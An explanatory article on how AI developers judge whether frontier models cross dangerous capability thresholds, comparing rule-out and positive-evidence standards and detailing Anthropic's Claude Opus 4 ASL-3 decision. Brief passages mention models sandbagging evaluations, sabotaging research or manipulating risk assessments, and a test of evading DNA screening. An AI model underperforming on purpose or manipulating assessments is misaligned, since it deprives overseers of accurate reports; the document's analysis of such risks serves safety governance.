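# "Cannot rule out" and "evidence of crossing": how AI developers decide that a model has reached a capability threshold

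## What does a developer decide when it judges a model against a capability threshold?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most advanced models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and what it will do if it finds them. Companies most often test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Most frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of a model, or unauthorised action by it, such as classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, limits on who may use the model, and security around the files that contain it. A threshold determination is the company's formal judgement on whether a model has reached a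 capability threshold. Test results seldom settle this, so the company also needs a rule about what to assume when it is unsure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of those used capability thresholds. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, comply with it, and explain in it how they define and assess thresholds. Companies that sign the European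 Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, compares thresholds based on training compute, risk and capability. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. An explicit limit on risk would be more direct. Aviation regulators set one for the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have accident records to work from, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The Forum still considers it an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

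### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps most clearly. The company starts with a threat model, an account of how some ability could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then derives a threshold in words. In biology and chemistry, the lower of its two thresholds covers a model that gives novices, people with only basic training in a relevant field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Uplift is the usual term for how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have.

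Nobody can test that directly, since it would mean watching novices make a weapon. OpenAI instead runs automated tests on each new model that the framework covers. For each test it sets an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. If more evidence seems necessary, the company can order what it calls deep dives, such as probing by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

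The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may stop there. If a score is above its indicative threshold, the group does not have to conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, because OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

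The level a developer assigns to a model determines which safeguards it needs. In OpenAI's scheme, a High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI may not release it until it has sufficiently reduced that risk. A Critical model opens up an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic now applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of classifiers, access controls, adversarial testing and security measures, to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

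Anthropic ties its thresholds less closely to specific tests. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

### One score, two verdicts

Suppose a company writes 100 questions, each about why a particular laboratory procedure failed. A panel of biologists averages 40 correct answers, so the company sets its indicative threshold at 40. Its new model answers 43 correctly. The company must then decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold in its framework, which is the ability to enable someone with a basic science degree to produce a known biological weapon.

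With 100 questions and a score of 43, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may be somewhat worse than the biologists or a good deal better. The company could shrink that margin by writing more questions, but it still wouldn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold. The test compares the model with experts on written questions, while the threshold is about a novice, who has to know what to ask, understand the reply and then do the work by hand. Troubleshooting is also only part of that work. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. For all these reasons, a score of 43 could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

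Testing could make a model look safer than it is. Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, is never complete, and users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

What the company does next depends on its standard of proof. Under the rule-out standard, it treats the threshold as reached unless it can show that the model falls short. A score of 43 is not enough to show that, so the company applies the stronger safeguards. Under the positive-evidence standard, it treats the threshold as reached only when evidence shows that the model has the capability. A score of 43 is not enough to show that either, so the company releases the model with the safeguards it already had. Two companies could agree on every fact about the test, and on how likely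 the model is to help a novice succeed, and still reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose a company estimates the probability *p* that its model has the capability in question. Under the rule-out standard, the company strengthens safeguards unless *p* is below some small figure, say 5%. Under the positive-evidence standard, it strengthens them only if *p* is above some large figure, say 90%. If the model had answered 8 questions out of 100, *p* might be 1%, and the company would not need new safeguards under either standard. If a trial had shown that novices succeeded at a harmless equivalent of the task with the model and failed without it, *p* might be 95%, and the company would strengthen safeguards under both. The standards lead to different decisions only when *p* falls between the two figures, as it does with a score of 43. These percentages are invented, and OpenAI, for one, sets none.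 The choice of standard determines what the company assumes while the evidence is inconclusive, and the wider the inconclusive range, the more determinations depend on that choice.

That range can be very wide. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its main framework written to meet new legal requirements. The company notes that some tests can help to rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. In the invented case, for example, a model must be able to explain a failed experiment to guide a novice through one, but it could do so and still be a poor guide.

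OpenAI also writes there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold, without direct evidence, when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Under this rule-out standard, the company makes a precautionary designation, applying a threshold's safeguards to a model without finding that the model has reached the threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took a similar approach. Anthropic considered its lighter ASL-2 protections appropriate for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which requires more than a lack of proof that the model has crossed one. Amazon's wording, which METR quotes, is closer to the positive-evidence standard, since its developers apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" a crossing.

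### Four verdicts

Developers announce most determinations in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with the model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models. The published determinations fall into four types.

A company may say it has ruled out that a model has reached the threshold. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that, in its tests, even its strongest models without any safeguards were too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity.

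A developer may instead say that it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and treat the threshold as reached. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in 2025, both because of weapons risks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical ability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could do this, but it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the tighter rules, and monitored every use of the model as an agent.

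A company can also find that it has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus that Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves, and Anthropic "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Such a finding does not require a positive test. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

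The remaining verdict is that the model has not reached the threshold, by which the company means that it lacks sufficient evidence of a crossing. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) recorded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic did not want to rely on that judgement alone, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It reached a similar verdict in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, issued the day before the November filing. According to Zinner, the company did not consider that this model had met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card is compatible with the filing, which is about where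 Anthropic expects its research to go rather than about a single model.

A system card may say that a model "does not cross" a threshold either because the company has ruled the threshold out or because it lacks evidence that the model has reached it. No new safeguards follow in either case. But a company that has ruled a threshold out has evidence of something the model cannot do, whereas a company that merely lacks evidence of a crossing could reverse its verdict after a better test, even if the model hasn't changed. To tell which is meant, the reader has to look for a statement of confidence near the verdict, and there may not be one. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it wrote of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol only that it had assessed the model at High rather than Critical, which could mean either.

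Under the rule-out standard, a lack of evidence that a model has reached a threshold is never enough to conclude that it hasn't. A company that treats it as enough is using the positive-evidence standard for that threshold, whatever the general wording of its framework.

### Who decides

Company executives make these decisions. At Anthropic, under the policy in force since July 2026, in-house experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily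 on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without its advice. A board committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

Those are the rules of April 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to replace them. On 18 August, it announced that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The assessments are carried out by its preparedness team, which the Financial Times reported had been disbanded in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In late September, OpenAI published *Towards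 safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the evidence it should have before continuing its most advanced training runs. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

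## How sure do the companies' written rules require them to be?

Companies' written rules differ on what the executives who make these decisions should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's rules have changed the most. It published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy began with a numerical safety margin, then required Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold, and ended up with no general rule for doubtful cases.

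### Anthropic's safety margin

In its early testing, Anthropic called the dangerous ability itself the red line. It also set a yellow line, a lower test score past which it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the red line. The 2023 policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power, so a sixfold increase improves a model as much as six times the computing power would with the old methods.

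The company needed a buffer because models keep improving between tests. It tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model just below the yellow line might have four times as much before the next test. With a sixfold buffer, the model would still fall short of the red line.

This only worked if Anthropic knew how far a given score was from a dangerous level, and it did not know. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omissions like these lower scores, so a model could stay under the yellow line when it should have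 crossed it. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure that month, in version 2.0, and stopped fixing its tests in advance. It explained in the change log that predefined tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before a model reached the real threshold. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each set beforehand.

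### A duty to show distance

From then on, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The fullest account is in version 2.2, from May 2025, which required Anthropic to show that the model was "unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Thresholds absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply after training.

The case had four parts. First, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm and argue that it had tested every substantial one. Second, its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and it had to check that low scores did not result from flaws in the tests. Third, it had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful help from the model. For this it tested versions without safety training, because it assumed attackers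 might get around the safeguards or steal the model. Fourth, it had to forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next full round of testing.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which is the plainest form of the rule-out standard. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. Once a model had ASL-3 protection, Anthropic still had to make the same kind of case about the next thresholds up, to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

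The duty did not cover every new model. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute in risky areas or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it, and the result for an earlier model in effect applied to it. If a full assessment found a model barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

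Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that cannot do a day's programming unaided is unlikely to replace a researcher. Once models passed the checkpoint, Anthropic had to start testing for the thresholds themselves.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was strict about who had to prove what, but much looser about how strong the proof had to be. Anthropic never attached a probability to "unlikely" or a distance to "sufficiently far". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough, so cautious and optimistic officeholders could have followed the policy faithfully and reached different verdicts on the same model.

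### What survives of that duty in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, no longer includes the promise to act as though a model had passed the threshold. Anthropic now promises to discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" in its regular risk reports, but it does not say what it will assume if it can't tell.

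Developers are now expected to make a case about the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than about the model's abilities. At each threshold a developer "should make a strong argument" that, for example, individual users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Good safeguards can support this argument even if the model is very capable. But this language is in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone while competitors might not. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

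The effect of uncertainty now depends on the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so it makes little practical difference whether models that already have these protections have reached the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires more of a model than it did in February. It then covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. With such a model, a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise lead the work. The threshold now includes less destructive weapons, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But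 the required ability is more specific, and a tester would have to compare the model with some of the best people in the field to establish it. Anthropic gives no rule for what to do if that comparison is unclear.

Its threshold for sabotage by AI systems is much easier to reach. For widely trusted systems with extensive access, it is enough that they could "plausible" carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. At first a developer may argue mainly that its systems are not capable enough. "As risk becomes harder to rule out", the developer is likely to need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the systems are not inclined to deceive. This is the part of the current text closest to the old duty.

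Anthropic has revised the AI research threshold repeatedly. Under the February version, the threshold was reached if Anthropic determined that a model could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Readers could have taken this to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. Under the July version, the threshold is reached if Anthropic determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five) or that AI progress is accelerating dramatically.

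For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Gains in AI multiply, so doubling the rate means squaring the year's improvement. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold. Anthropic needs grounds for believing that progress has sped up or will, but it only has to find it plausible that AI caused much of the speed-up. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI tools help enormously but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same.

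Some of Anthropic's obligations now start only with a positive finding. The policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on similar findings. One applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies only if there is "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Version 2.2 required the company to act when it did not know, but these clauses let it continue, although it says it may still pause.

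Instead of setting a default, Anthropic offers its reasoning for others to judge. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, expresses confidence in words. It is "unlikely" that the company's models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models' covert abilities may be greater than it believes. Readers can weigh these claims against one another, but the policy sets no level of confidence that they must reach. The policy's strongest wording on proof is a recommendation, again to the industry as a whole, for "very high evidentiary standards" when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the results.

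### OpenAI's judgement calls

OpenAI has left more to judgement from the start. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the company aims for tests with both "high precision and high recall", meaning that they give few false alarms and miss few dangerous models. Setting a lower indicative threshold generally improves recall but reduces precision. OpenAI does not say which it would prioritise.

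If the model that answered 43 questions correctly belonged to OpenAI, and a deep dive was also inconclusive, the framework would not specify what the Safety Advisory Group should conclude.

Several smaller rules cover doubtful cases, and most of them favour caution. OpenAI must test any new deployment that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks it has not already addressed. It starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before it formally decides whether the model has. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, known as sandbagging, OpenAI suggests finding a way around it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the true score. The exception is for models that OpenAI derives from one it has already judged to be below High, for instance by compressing it. These ordinarily need no new measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant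 gain in ability.

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend releasing a High model only if it is "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk". The framework does not require similar confidence for concluding that a model is not High, although that conclusion removes the need for the safeguards. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the document has too little on the level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

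In practice OpenAI has been stricter than its written rules require. It writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing thresholds when it could not rule out that they had, as an example of the safety margins it applies "out of an abundance of caution", but it does not promise to do so again. OpenAI does commit to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that justification.

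The missing rule became important in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical ability. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and to add extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical. Version 2 doesn't say whether OpenAI must halt development of a model that only might be Critical.

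According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some training and testing continued under stricter security. Separately, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework but did not provide any new wording with the announcement.

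OpenAI was still using the old text two weeks later. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to believe that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it referred readers to the April 2025 framework. Its September guidelines for training runs call for safety cases, which it defines as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. It describes safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release.

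OpenAI's planned safety cases resemble the "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy. Both require the company to argue that the risk is acceptable, and whether the model has reached a particular threshold is only part of that argument. Doubt about a threshold would matter less if the safety case were well made, but a company could more easily explain the doubt away with a poor one, because the rule no longer determines the outcome.

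### Alerts, unique abilities and scores

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its framework has a stage between an ordinary test result and a crossing. In the February 2025 version, the company also set an alert threshold for its tests, low enough to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The alert serves the same purpose as Anthropic's yellow line but has a different consequence. Past the yellow line, Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. When a Google DeepMind model sets off an alert, the company has to analyse the case and draw up a response plan, but the framework ties its main safeguards to the critical level. The company can therefore judge that a model has set off the alert without crossing the critical level.

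Meta set a more demanding test in its first Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025. To count as a critical risk, a model had to "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta had identified. A model would not meet that test if an attacker could carry out the same attack with other tools, even if the model made it much easier. To find that a model met the test, Meta's assessors would need evidence about the model and about everything else available to an attacker. A lower tier covered models that gave significant uplift without making an attack possible. Meta would not release those until it had reduced the risk.

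xAI used a number. In its August 2025 framework, the company's criterion for releasing a system was that it should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. That measures how reliably the system refuses, so a very capable model can pass and a weak but compliant one can fail. Doubt about the model's ability doesn't enter into it. The figure looks more exact than it is, too. If a model answered 3 of 100 test queries, the measured rate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. A company that wanted to be sure of staying under 5% would have to specify how sure, and test enough queries to show it.

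The table compares the texts discussed here, with Anthropic's old and new rules side by side.

| Company and text | Default under doubt | Who must show what | Fixed degree of confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Treat the threshold as reached | Anthropic must show that the model is far from it | No, only "unlikely" and "sufficiently far" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No general rule; for sabotage, plausibility is enough | Anthropic states whether it believes it has crossed, and explains the remaining risk | No |
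| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | No rule; further testing is possible | The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and advises the leadership | No |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | An alert leads to analysis and a response plan | The company judges whether the model has reached the critical level | No |
| Meta (February 2025) | The wording calls for a positive finding | Assessors must find that the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | No |
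| xAI (August 2025) | Doubt about ability does not affect the criterion | The company must show that the system answers few restricted queries | A limit of one in 20, with no confidence level |

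## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without finding that it had crossed?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It had not found that the model could give novices significant help with a weapon, but it could not rule this out. The company had thought this might happen since February, when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

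Sonnet 3.7's results were already hard to interpret. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task, which fell between Anthropic's two cutoffs. A score below 50% would rule out the ASL-3 threshold, and a score above 80% would count as reaching it. In two trials, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.1 times as high as the plans of people with only the internet. One Anthropic employee's plan scored 91%, but even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concluded that the model was still "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

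After that release, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice in getting them right. So Anthropic had largely settled the safeguards for Opus 4 before it finished testing the model. It still needed the tests to determine whether Opus 4 required stronger safeguards, and whether Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, could stay at ASL-2.

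### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Any model with the dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test, so a low score shows that the model lacks the ability. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually require trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Anthropic concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

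Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, which have no refusal training. Some versions did better in biology and others in programming, so it gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version had achieved on each test.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published evidence is almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied instead on analysis by British and American government institutes. A US nuclear security agency tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

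### The weapons-planning trial

The test closest to the threshold was a new version of the planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without safeguards. Participants could use any software but got no hints about how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the main steps.

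The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. People with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, 2.53 times as high, and people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, 1.70 times as high. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. The uplift from Opus 4 was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic found the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

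The size of the trial supports that reading. Anthropic does not say whether the ± figures are standard deviations or 95% confidence intervals for the averages. By a rough calculation with nine people per group, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations, or from about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are confidence intervals. Both ranges include 2.8. Sonnet 4's range stays below 2.8 in the first case and reaches about 3.0 in the second.

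Grading added more uncertainty. When Deloitte applied an updated rubric to the Sonnet 3.7 trial, the uplift fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53. Opus 4 was about a tenth below the line, so an increase of that size would have put it well above.

The trial could hardly have shown that a model had crossed the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, short of the five-fold mark. Anthropic also gave an alternative mark of 0.8, which meant an average score of 80% in the Sonnet 3.7 trials. The Opus 4 group scored 17 points below that.

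Anthropic also regards written trials as much weaker evidence than real-world ones, because an attacker with a good plan still needs materials, persistence and the practical skill known as tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. If so, a good written plan would be more worrying, though a trial of eight people doing basic procedures cannot settle the point.

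### The other biological tests

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days and reported on whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Two long virology tasks required the model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark for ruling ASL-3 in. It wrote that the results increased its concern, but it did not treat the higher score as a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

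In the remaining tests, the models had to interpret virology images and text, answer 33 questions about biological weapons, and design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The last test consisted of four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Line set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's reading for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
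| Weapons-planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Too close to rule ASL-3 out |
| Questioning by Deloitte experts | None; written judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | More concern, no finding |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.635 | More concern, no finding |
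| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | No longer useful, since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 | Well below the line, but the grading is unreliable |
| Evading DNA screening | A workable design that evades several screens, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached | Line not reached |
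| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four tasks | Three of four | Close to human level on three | Line not reached |

The tests that Opus 4 failed were weak evidence that it had not crossed the threshold. Graders of the knowledge questions disagreed enough to make the score unreliable, and Anthropic had already said in the Sonnet 3.7 card that LAB-Bench was no longer valid for ruling out a capability.

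Sonnet 4's results were also mixed. It scored above 50% on both virology tasks, in the middle zone that Anthropic had said would require further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in mark and, after considering the rest of the evidence, ruled out ASL-3 for it. Opus 4's score of 0.72 was in the same zone but added to the case for stronger safeguards, because Anthropic weighed each score with the other evidence instead of counting passes and failures.

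### How the results became a decision

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Anthropic's documents suggest that it relied heavily on comparison with Sonnet 3.7, the last model it had cleared. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough from the threshold, but with a warning. It could not extend that judgment to Opus 4 because of the new model's "clearly superior performance" on important tests. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly, so the earlier judgment still applied to it.

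This method does not require knowing which score corresponds to a real danger, but it depends on the earlier verdict being right. If Sonnet 3.7 was closer to the threshold than Anthropic believed, even a modest improvement on it could have mattered.

Anthropic described the safeguards as "a precautionary, provisional action" and explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

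Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, followed the rule-out standard, and Anthropic said it couldn't rule out the threshold for Opus 4. The policy therefore required ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not the model had crossed. The announcement makes the decision sound more voluntary by presenting it as consistent with a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution". When Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether ASL-3 was required, it meant that it did not know whether the model was dangerous enough to need the protections.

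In Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic was worried about novice terrorists, and Kaplan gave the example of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Kaplan said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it ...", so the company wanted to "bias towards caution".

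Kaplan argued that most terrorist methods might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions, so a small chance of helping one attacker could outweigh a good deal of inconvenience to everyone else. Anthropic also had reasons to limit that inconvenience. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, and Kaplan told TIME that the company did not want to affect customers. It therefore aimed the new filters at weapons that could cause a pandemic rather than at every lesser misuse.

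### Ruling out ASL-4

The policy also required Anthropic to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4. For weapons, that meant showing that Opus 4 could not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by designing new weapons. Anthropic was much more confident that it could rule out ASL-4 than ASL-3, although it had less evidence.

Anthropic ran no trial with people for this threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a rough proxy for the creativity needed to make a new weapon. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.1. Human experts had not yet taken the test, but SecureBio expected them to score around 0.1, so both models were probably well above them. Anthropic could not say which score would be worrying, but it took the two models' similar scores as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not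 a big advance. Opus 4's score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right.

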